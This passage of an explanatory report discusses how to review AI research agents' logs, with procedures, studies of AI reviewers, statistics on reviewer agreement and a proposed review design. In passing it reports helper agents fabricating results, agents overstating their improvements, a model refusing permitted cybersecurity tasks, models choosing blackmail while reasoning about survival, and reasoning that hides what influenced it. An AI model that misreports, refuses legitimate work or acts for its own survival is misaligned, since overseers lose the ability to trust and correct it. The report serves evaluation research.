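Anyone with the logs can check how much money an agent spent or whether it broke a rule. The first three explanations depend much more on the reader's idea of what a good researcher would have done, and the coauthors disagreed about them. Some saw a lack of creativity or judgment, while others saw faulty logic or "epistemic lock-in" (sticking to an early conclusion). Kirgis and colleagues kept the label "creative problem solving" because it describes what the task required, and they acknowledge that the choice was subjective.

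The log readers also knew that the runs had failed, which could have led them to see more faults, as it did the physicians in Zwaan and colleagues' experiment. Before Kirgis and colleagues' own experiment, 7 of 12 collaborators predicted that any failure would come from poor creativity or judgment. Kirgis and colleagues admit that they may have noticed failures that fitted their expectations more readily than others. They also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence.

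The logs contradicted several predictions, however, so the readers weren't just confirming what they already believed. Nine of 11 collaborators expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't fix, but the agents overcame every technical obstacle except one bug in the software they ran on. Seven expected selective reporting, but the team found no significant sign of it. The helper agents invented or misstated results five times, but the main agent caught every case.

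A harder problem is that none of the runs succeeded, so there is no way to compare how often a behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs. *Log analysis is necessary*, which has the same lead author, recommends making that comparison before blaming a behaviour for the failures. Settling on an approach after five hours may be a bad habit, but agents that write good papers might do it too.

The set-up may also have contributed, because the agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues think this may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards arguing that no detector could exist.

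They published the reviews, along with the logs of the personas run, so that others can check their reading. But they held back the detailed TabPFN logs because the original paper wasn't yet public in August 2026. Until those logs come out, other experts can't judge whether the agent dropped its signals too soon.

### Would a newer agent do better?

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, the company's agent software. This agent also ran experiments that were too small and made no original contribution, though it found and used a real dataset in which the data had shifted. The original authors did not score this run, so the verdict is the team's own.

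This agent mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with almost 100 hours left. Kirgis and colleagues count this as the same failure mode, but the first agent needed to keep going, while this one needed to save money for its main experiments.

The results are from the summer of 2026, and models have changed since. The team planned further tests with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, but no repeat of the two evaluations appears to have come out by early December. In October, Kanke tested later models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, but gave them a different task, which was to start from published papers with available code and look for follow-up ideas. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* points out that a test run only once shows how the models of that time performed, and that only repeats on later models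 can show progress.

Anyone who repeats the evaluation should also decide in advance which runs will count, because a developer could otherwise generate many papers and mention only the best. In the evaluation described in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the researchers registered five runs beforehand and committed to reporting every run they started, without excluding or repeating any after seeing the result.

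### Procedures for reading logs

Most published advice on log analysis is about finding a specific behaviour in thousands of logs. *Log analysis is necessary* proposes four principles:

1. Decide what the analysis is for, such as checking whether a test score reflects real ability.
2. Make sure the log contains what that purpose requires. To judge whether an agent cheated, for instance, a reviewer needs its full instructions.
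3. Write a rubric for recognising the behaviour, and compare its results with human judgments, preferably on logs that nobody used to write it.
4. Measure how often the behaviour occurs in successes and in failures, and don't claim that it causes either without an experiment.

The paper applies them to a test of AI customer service for an airline. The team looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those on which better agents did worse, and used AI models and then people to check whether the tasks were faulty. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. In some, the answer key required a cancellation that the airline's policy forbade. When the team removed the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent solved on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

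Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, set out a seven-step procedure. The analyst decides on the purpose, organises the logs, reads some of them, narrows the question, builds a "scanner" (an automated check for some pattern), validates it against human labels and then uses the results. They suggest reading logs from runs of different lengths, runs that barely passed or failed, and suspiciously quick successes.

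Dubois and colleagues give the worked example of a scanner for refusals, in which a model declines to do the task. The scanner matched human labels on 99% of 400 samples. They considered one researcher's labels enough because refusals are fairly objective. For subjective qualities, they call for several human raters, who ideally don't know the scanner's output or the result the researcher hopes for. Whether an agent gave up on an idea too early is clearly a subjective question.

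They also list open questions, including how quickly scanners become unreliable as logs get longer and whether a scale from 0 to 100 works better than one from 0 to 10. The finer scale may not help, since reviewers of hospital deaths were no more reliable with percentages than with five categories.

### What 6,390 transcripts revealed

The UK AI Security Institute had nine models attempt 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times each and kept all 6,390 transcripts. Many were over 10,000 words long, so staff first read a sample of failed attempts at ten tasks, then used keyword searches and AI models to look for what they had noticed.

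One model refused to do the work in about 30% of its attempts. It usually entered its refusals into the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Someone who saw only its score might have concluded that it lacked the skill. Other models gave up less openly, by declaring the task impossible or asking the user for help.

Hard refusals were easy to count because the model used nearly the same words each time. Agents have no standard wording for poor research decisions, so a keyword search for "abandon" would find sensible decisions along with hasty ones.

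The institute wants a stricter procedure for the manual reading, in which staff define what counts as an issue, record whether each feature is present, and sample transcripts to estimate how common each feature is. Staff who start with failures could also miss bad decisions in runs that succeeded anyway, as reviewers do in a morbidity and mortality conference.

### AI models as reviewers

Logs are so long that laboratories would like AI models to read them. *Log analysis is necessary* considers the objection that the AI reviewer may be as unreliable as the agent. It answers that looking for one behaviour in a text is much easier than carrying out thousands of steps coherently.

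*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models review research agents' logs and reports. The agents searched for information and wrote reports with citations. An AI editor took a log or report and inserted one specific fault, such as a misreading of a search result. Two people with graduate-level expertise then confirmed that the fault was there and that the original didn't have it (kappa 0.86). The AI reviewer scored both versions and passed if it scored the original higher.

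| Kind of fault | Pairs | Best model's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 140 | 45.7% |
| Use of tools | 132 | 54.5% |
| Final report | 200 | 47.5% |

A reviewer that overlooked the fault would often give both versions the same score, which counted as a failure, so these rates don't mean that the models did worse than guessing. But even the best models failed to mark down roughly half of the faulty versions.

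When GPT-5.4 looked for reasoning faults, its success rate rose from 37.1% when it read the whole log to 55.7% when it judged one step at a time. Reading the whole log worked better for faults that depend on context, such as shallow reflection on earlier results. Research decisions also need to be judged in context, because a reviewer can't tell whether an agent dropped an idea too soon without knowing what it had already tried and how much time remained.

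Using a rubric consistently helped models judge final reports, but gave mixed results for logs. Wang and colleagues suggest that weaker models struggle to follow a long log and rate several qualities at once. The models they tested date from May 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

Access to the agent's files also affects how well a reviewer identifies faults. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI reviewers with human experts on 50 runs by research agents. One reviewer read only the transcript, in a single pass. The other could open the agent's data and run its code, and it had to support every criticism with evidence such as a line number. The second reviewer agreed more closely with the experts on which faults were present, with a kappa of 0.75 against 0.53 for the first. Some faults can't be detected without the files, such as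 when a paper describes a method that the agent never ran. However, the experts had used the same 50 runs to refine their definitions, so agreement on new runs may be lower than 0.75.

AI reviewers also seem less dependable on broad questions of scientific merit. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), an automated grader agreed with experts on about 80% of the major weaknesses that they had raised as reviewers and that its rubrics covered. Agreement was about 69% on scientific quality and impact. In the shadow evaluations, the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but mixed them with minor complaints and mostly gave a "weak reject" when the experts rejected the papers outright. Since both papers were bad, it is also possible that the AI reviewers would have rejected any paper.

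*From Scores to Process Evidence*, the abstract of a talk at ICML 2026, proposes dividing the work between experts and software. Experts first decide what counts as success and what to look for. Software then goes through the log and prepares a summary of the run, a list of key decision points, and links to the evidence for each. The experts make the judgment. This would save a lot of reading, but reviewers may never find out about a decision that the software left off the list. Giving surgeons a prepared case summary has the same drawback. The abstract gives no results and doesn't specify where assistance ends and automated judgment begins.

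### Do experts agree about an agent's decisions?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how much independent experts agree on the quality of a research agent's decisions after reading its log. The closest evidence is about other judgments.

Fei and colleagues had three experts label the failures in 50 logs and reached a kappa of 0.85. That is far above most figures for doctors, but it came only after five rounds in which the experts revised the categories until they agreed. As with doctors who discussed cases in pairs, a different group might agree with them far less than they agreed with each other. The labels describe types of failure, such as a report that contradicts the code. The labels closest to decision quality are those about an agent's thinking, and Fei and colleagues have less confidence in them.

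After finishing their review of the airline test, the researchers discovered that a team at Amazon had already checked the same 50 tasks. The two teams, working separately, agreed on whether the task was faulty in 41 cases (kappa = 0.64). Here, too, reviewers could often decide whether a task was faulty by comparing the answer key with a written policy.

*Toward Counterfactual Learning for Selective Re-Examination in Agentic Visual Search* (2026) did ask people to judge an agent's decisions, though not in research. Three raters, who didn't see the correct answers, judged whether an agent that searches images was right to look at part of a picture again. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.73. They agreed less on whether the agent's written thoughts matched its actions, which is another reason to be careful with written reasoning. Raters can look at the picture themselves, but they can't tell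 just by looking at an abandoned research idea whether it deserved more time.

Agreement is lower when experts judge research itself. For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI-generated research ideas, and the average correlation between their scores was 0.57. They agreed least on soundness. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), people with graduate training compared pairs of AI-written research reports. Two people who saw the same pair agreed 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The study used only ten pairs, some of which may have been close in quality.

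Reviewers can grade an agent's choices without judging their quality directly by comparing them with those of human researchers. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) does this for 152 papers, scoring agents on how closely their ideas, experiments and papers match what the human authors produced. The comparison is easy to repeat, but an agent loses marks for making a different choice that is just as good.

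*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that damage correct work after someone falsely tells them it is wrong. Researchers could adapt its scoring protocol to measure agreement between reviewers directly. Two experts independently score an agent's decisions in 60 runs and quote the log event that supports each score. They don't know which agent they are judging, but they see how each run ended, so outcome bias could inflate their agreement.

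## A review design for agent logs, worked through

Suppose a laboratory has four research agents and wants to know which one makes the best decisions. The design proposed below takes its parts from studies of hospitals, investors and AI agents, but nobody appears to have tested them together.

1. Draw runs at random, whether or not they succeeded.
2. List the decision points in each run and draw one at random.
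3. Show a reviewer the log up to that point and ask what the agent could reasonably do next.
4. Reveal the agent's choice. The reviewer writes a judgement and gives a rating.
5. Collect all the ratings before any reviewers discuss the case.
6. Reveal how the decision turned out and ask for a second rating.

### Choosing runs and decisions

The laboratory can copy the sampling method from a weekend-care study of 20 English hospital trusts. Bion, Aldridge and colleagues (2017), in *Two-epoch cross-sectional case record review protocol comparing quality of care*, planned to draw emergency admissions at random instead of reviewing deaths. They gave each trust a list of 260 admissions to ensure that it could supply 200 records even if some were missing. A laboratory should also draw spare runs and report how many logs were incomplete, because those may be the runs that crashed.

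Dubois and colleagues suggest sampling rare but important cases at a higher rate, which is fine as long as the average corrects for it. If suspiciously quick successes make up 5% of all runs but half the sample, they should still count for only 5% of the agent's score.

Decision points are easy to miss in a long log. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that works overnight, reads more than 120 papers and runs 46 experiments. It also narrows six families of models to two and adopts a scoring rule that discards partly correct answers. Both choices affect every later finding. The paper's tool, also called Atlas, draws a run as a tree of the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, along with its reasons. In a trial, 14 researchers said the tool made the agent's decisions clearer than a standard display of the chat and files did. Their impressions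 don't show whether the tree included every important decision.

Software can also list decisions that never happened. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which scores research from logs, guards against this by requiring an AI model to quote the log for every item it extracts. A program then discards any item whose quote isn't in the log. This check doesn't catch decisions the software missed, so someone should also read a few logs in full and count them. Sorting decisions by type, as Zeng and colleagues do with ten types, would let the laboratory compare agents on the same kind of decision.

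### What the reviewer sees

A program cuts the log just before the decision. The reviewer gets the task, the earlier results, the remaining time and money, and whatever the agent had in context, but not the agent's name. Bion and colleagues likewise planned to copy only the records from the first seven days of each hospital stay, because they wanted to study care around admission.

The reviewer then writes down what a competent researcher might do next, before seeing what the agent did. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains why this order matters when an agent learns from comparisons between its choices and alternatives. Someone who picks the alternative after seeing the agent's choice can make a bad choice look good by picking something worse. A reviewer who saw the agent's choice first could make the same mistake.

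A reviewer who has read many logs may recognise an agent by its style even when its name is hidden. Shi and colleagues measured six research habits, such as whether an agent states a hypothesis before testing it. The underlying model explained a median of 43% of the variation in these habits, while the task explained 7%. The laboratory can check whether reviewers recognise agents by asking them to guess which agent produced each log.

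### The form, filled in

In an invented case, an agent is trying to improve a small language model's mathematics. It suspects that training on easy examples before hard ones will help, and writes that a gain of 2 percentage points would be worth having. Earlier in the run, it trained three models with identical settings except for the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. They scored 59%, 61% and 63%. The agent now trains one model with the examples in random order and another with them ordered from easy to hard. They score 61.0% and 60.4%. The agent writes that the ordering doesn't help and moves on. It has 150 GPU-hours (hours on one training chip) left, and each training run takes one GPU-hour.

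| Question | Reviewer's entry |
|---|---|
| Reasonable options, written before seeing the choice | Train more models of each kind, or set the idea aside and return to it if time remains |
| What did the agent do? | Dropped the idea after one run of each kind |
| What did the evidence show about the idea? (for, against, mixed, inconclusive, can't tell) | Inconclusive. The difference was 0.6 points, and identical runs had differed by up to 4. |
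| Could the test have detected the effect? | Hardly. It had about a one in ten chance. |
| Did the agent look for errors? | Yes. It read 20 of the scored answers. |
| What would a better test have cost? | About 32 of the remaining 150 GPU-hours |
| Judgement | The agent had already seen how much scores vary between seeds and ignored it. It could have postponed the idea, but it had no grounds to call it false. |
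| Rating, from 1 (no reasonable case for the choice) to 5 (as good as any option) | 2 |
| Second rating, after learning the outcome | 3. "The idea doesn't work, so little was lost." |
| Did the outcome reveal a fact missing from the log? | No |

The agent's test was underpowered, meaning too small to detect the effect it was looking for. The three identical runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, about 2 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard error of 2 × √2, or about 2.8 points. A real gain of 2 points would produce a difference of more than two standard errors only about 10% of the time. With 16 runs of each kind, the standard error would fall to 0.7 points and that chance would rise to about 80%. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that underpowered tests and single-seed results are widespread in studies by agents.

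The form includes a question about what the evidence showed, because whether an experiment passed its test is a poor guide to that. In Kanke's study, the AI reviewers found the evidence informative in half of the experiments that missed the pass mark their agent had set, and inconclusive in 20% of those that passed. These figures cover only experiments that the study's AI auditors had judged sound.

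Another reviewer might reasonably give this decision a 3, because 32 GPU-hours is a lot of compute for a possible gain of 2 points, but couldn't reasonably call the evidence "against".

### Before and after the outcome

Bion and colleagues told reviewers not to discuss cases with each other, but let them ask a senior doctor about unclear records. Reviewers of agent logs can meet after submitting their first ratings. If one of them has missed a fact, the laboratory can record a corrected rating next to the original.

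The log of a dropped idea contains no outcome to show the reviewer, so the laboratory has to produce one. Here it trains 16 models of each kind and finds a gain of 0.1 points. After seeing this result, the reviewer raises the rating from 2 to 3 without naming any new fact. This is outcome bias, so the grade stays at 2.

The laboratory can measure this bias over many reviews. If ratings rise by 0.3 on average after good outcomes and fall by 0.4 after bad ones, the outcome has moved them 0.7 points apart. This probably understates the bias, because some reviewers will stick to their first rating. The laboratory could get a better estimate by giving some randomly chosen reviewers the outcome before their only rating. Those ratings wouldn't count toward the agents' grades.

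### Many runs read once, or a few read often

The laboratory also has to decide how many reviewers should read each run. Without figures for agent logs, it has to use the UK hospital shares from Manaseki-Holland and colleagues, which are 0.27 for the records, 0.14 for reviewer severity and 0.58 for the residual. The shares for agents may be quite different.

If reviewers read *R* runs *k* times each, and a different reviewer does every review, then

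variance of the agent's mean score = 0.27/R + 0.72/(R × k)

With 80 reviews per agent, the second part is always 0.72/80 = 0.009. The first part shrinks as the number of runs grows:

| Runs | Readings of each | Variance of the agent's mean | Reliability of one run's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 0.012 | 0.27 |
| 40 | 2 | 0.016 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.023 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.043 | 0.79 |

To compare agents, the laboratory should have each of 80 runs read once, since one unusually harsh rating will hardly affect the comparison. But if it wants to reward a particular run in training, or find out whether one decision was negligent, it needs about ten people to read the same log, because the other 79 ratings can't correct a harsh rating of that run.

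This assumes that the runs already exist. If the laboratory has to pay for new ones, the best number of readings per run for comparing agents is

k = √((0.72 / 0.27) × (cost of a run / cost of a review))

or one reading if the formula gives less than one. The researchers whom Suh and colleagues interviewed mostly needed between half an hour and more than two hours to make sense of a run. Suppose a review takes two hours and costs $300. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, report research runs that cost from about $60 to $1,000. At $60 a run, one reading is best, and at $1,000, three are. For a $3,000 run like those of Kirgis and colleagues, the best number is five. A laboratory with $90,000 could then pay for 20 runs read five times, with a variance of 0.021, or 27 runs read once, with a variance of 0.037.

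### Spreading the reviewers

Few laboratories have 80 reviewers. If four people each read 20 runs by one agent, their severity no longer averages out well, and the variance of the agent's mean rises from 0.012 to

0.27/80 + 0.14/4 + 0.58/80 = 0.046

Most of this problem disappears if every reviewer reads the same number of runs by each agent, because a harsh reviewer then lowers all the agents' scores equally. Bion and colleagues planned their study this way. Each of 80 reviewers would read 60 records, three from each of the 20 trusts. A second reviewer would independently read one in five records, to measure agreement. Reviewers would see the records in random order, so that practice and fatigue didn't favour any group. After each reviewer had completed ten reviews, the researchers would look for "hawks" and "doves", reviewers who were extremely harsh or lenient.

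A smaller version for the four agents could use 20 reviewers, who each read four runs by every agent, for a total of 80 reviews per agent. If 48 of each agent's runs get one reading and 16 get two, the laboratory has 64 pairs of readings across the four agents. Each reviewer could also reread a couple of runs some months later, to help separate stable opinions from passing errors. All four agents should work on the same research questions, so that none of them gets easier decisions.

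Assuming the hospital figures, this plan could reliably detect a difference between two agents only if it were at least about 0.4 standard deviations of a single rating. The hospital study, which had 4,000 records, was designed to detect a difference of 0.08 points on a five-point scale.

### Restarting the agent from a decision

Besides rerunning a whole project, a laboratory can often return an agent to an earlier decision and have it choose differently. Meng and colleagues do this with agents that answer questions by searching documents. They save the state of the agent's tools before a decision, run both the chosen action and a feasible alternative, and let the same agent finish the task after each one.

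value of the choice = average result after the choice − average result after the alternative

Others have used the same idea. *CHILL-Harness* (2026) saves an agent's context, memory, tools, files and progress, then compares two ways of continuing the work. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removes one document from a search agent's results and replays the run from that point to find out what the document contributed.

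One restart of each kind isn't enough, because the same agent can get very different results from the same starting point. When Cai and colleagues ran an agent eight times on one task, its best scores ranged from 68 to 100. Single runs on that task had a standard deviation of about 13. If restarts vary as much, an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference requires

2 × (2.8 × 13 / 10)² ≈ 27 restarts for each choice

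or 54 in total. Their runs on tasks of this kind cost $60 to $250 each, so judging one early decision would cost roughly $3,000 to $14,000. For an agent that spends $3,000 a run, it would cost $162,000. A restart from halfway through would cost about half as much.

To limit the number of replays, Meng and colleagues predict the value of each decision and replay only a random subset to correct the predictions. Suppose the predicted value is 0.10, the true value is 0.30 and the chance of a replay is one in four. Without a replay, the estimate stays at 0.10. If a replay shows 0.30, the error of 0.20 is multiplied by four and added to the prediction, giving 0.10 + 4 × 0.20 = 0.90. The estimates average 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.30, the true value, although each one is far off. The method is therefore better for estimating the average value of many decisions than for judging a single one.

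The alternative should be something the agent might really have done. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tried to change models' decisions by inserting sentences into their reasoning. Handwritten sentences had small and unstable effects, while sentences the model itself produced when it tried again had larger ones. To study an agent that dropped an idea, the laboratory could rerun the decision until the agent chooses to keep testing. If it drops the idea every time, the measured effect is exactly zero, however important the decision was, as Mahale (2026) points out in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*.

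Mahale also shows why the laboratory must rerun the agent's actual choice as well as the alternative. In a simulated four-step run, the first step can't affect the result. Yet restarting there shifts the average result away from the original as much as restarting at the decisive second step does, because both restarts also redo the later steps. If the laboratory reruns both choices from the same point, the later steps vary equally for both, and an irrelevant choice shows no effect on average.

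Some limits remain even with unlimited restarts. An idea may pay off only after weeks of work, so stopping both branches after a day would favour ideas that pay off quickly. The result also depends on the agent that continues the work, and a good idea may look worthless because that agent can't carry it out. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) excludes tools with real side effects, and a research agent that has emailed someone or published a file can't fully return to the earlier state.

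Measuring the results is harder still, because open-ended research has no numerical score, unlike all the tasks that Cai and colleagues used. Experts would have to grade a paper from every branch instead. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in single experts' ratings would take about 63 papers from each side.

Restarts also can't remove the luck of whether an idea was true. In the invented case, training on easy examples first doesn't help, so every restart that tests it further will waste GPU-hours. Dropping the idea will then look wise, even though it was a poor decision given what the agent knew.

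To judge the habit of dropping ideas after weak tests, the laboratory needs many different ideas, some of which work. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable method, although it was applied to customer service, tool use and coding. During a run, software randomly decides at each eligible point whether to intervene, for example by having the agent's next action reviewed. Averaging over many runs shows how much the intervention helps for each type of decision. A laboratory could randomly require a larger test half the times an agent is about to drop an idea. It wouldn't need to save or restore anything, but it would learn only the average value of the larger test, not whether a particular decision was good.

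### Objections to borrowing from medicine and finance

Doctors can often point to a guideline, but researchers have no agreed standard for when to give up on an idea. Shi and colleagues treat persisting or changing direction after a bad result as a matter of style and don't score it. Their findings are also a reason not to penalise every quick change of direction. On a set of chip-design tasks, the fourth and later attempts at an idea made up 36% of experiments but produced only 10% of the real gains. On 9 of the 10 tasks they compared, the best run tried more new ideas in its second half than the worst run did.

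The proposed form only partly answers this objection. Researchers can agree that an inconclusive test doesn't disprove an idea but disagree about whether the idea deserves another test, so the form separates questions about the evidence from the overall rating. When the same reviewers rate different agents, their ratings can still show which agent they prefer, but can't establish that a single decision fell below a professional standard, because no such standard exists. Kirgis and colleagues note that about half of the variation in review scores at NeurIPS was subjective, and ratings of agents' decisions may be at least as subjective.

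Research also has no common measure of value like investment returns. Kanke came close to the trading study's comparison with a random sale. Agents proposed and ranked five small experiments, and all five were then attempted. An agent's top-ranked experiment was the most valuable of the five in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But there was no evidence that choosing it was better than choosing the experiment the agent had written down first. The average advantage was 3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −8 to 15.

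This comparison cost about $15 for a single agent's five experiments, including the cost of proposing them. However, "most valuable" was the opinion of three AI models that had seen the results and tended to rank experiments higher if they had passed. A stock's return, by contrast, doesn't depend on who calculates it. If a research task has a reliable score, the laboratory can use it to measure what a decision was worth. Otherwise it has only ratings, which can't measure that, although they can rank agents.

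The agent's written reasoning may also mislead reviewers. Macar and colleagues studied AI models that chose blackmail in a fictional scenario and wrote about their own survival while deciding. Removing the sentences about survival hardly changed how often they did so. In another experiment, a hint changed a model's answers, but its reasoning never mentioned the hint. Agents' accounts of their results can be unreliable too. Shi and colleagues checked the improvements agents claimed on two benchmarks and found that only 16% were real on one and 29% on the other.

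Reviewers can judge the choice in the ordering experiment well from the results the agent had, because the scores alone show that the test was too weak. This approach works less well when the agent's motive matters. If an agent writes that it dropped an idea to save money, the laboratory could test this by restarting the agent with a larger budget and seeing whether it still drops the idea. When a log contains no reasoning, reviewers may have to answer "can't tell".

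Finally, research decisions may be too closely linked to grade separately. Shah considers a failure that happens only if two steps both go wrong. Correcting either step prevents it, so testing them one at a time makes each look fully responsible. Shah instead averages a step's effect over different combinations of the other steps. In a simulation where the two steps together accounted for 0.91 of the risk of failure, this method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45. But a research run with hundreds of steps has too many combinations for a full calculation.

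Even in a simple chain of steps, there can be more than one reasonable answer to which step was responsible for the result. Mahale compared two rules for finding that step. One picks the last step where a different choice could still have changed the result, and the other picks the step whose own choice made the most difference. The two rules picked different steps in 52 of 60 simulated runs.

Reviewers can avoid some of this by grading a short episode instead of a single step. In the ordering experiment, choosing a tiny test and dropping the idea belong in one episode, because dropping it would have been reasonable after a good test. Other decisions affect the whole run. If an agent picks an unpromising research question on the first day, it may handle every later decision well and still produce nothing useful. A random sample of decision points will rarely include that first choice, so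 the laboratory should have reviewers grade it separately in every run.
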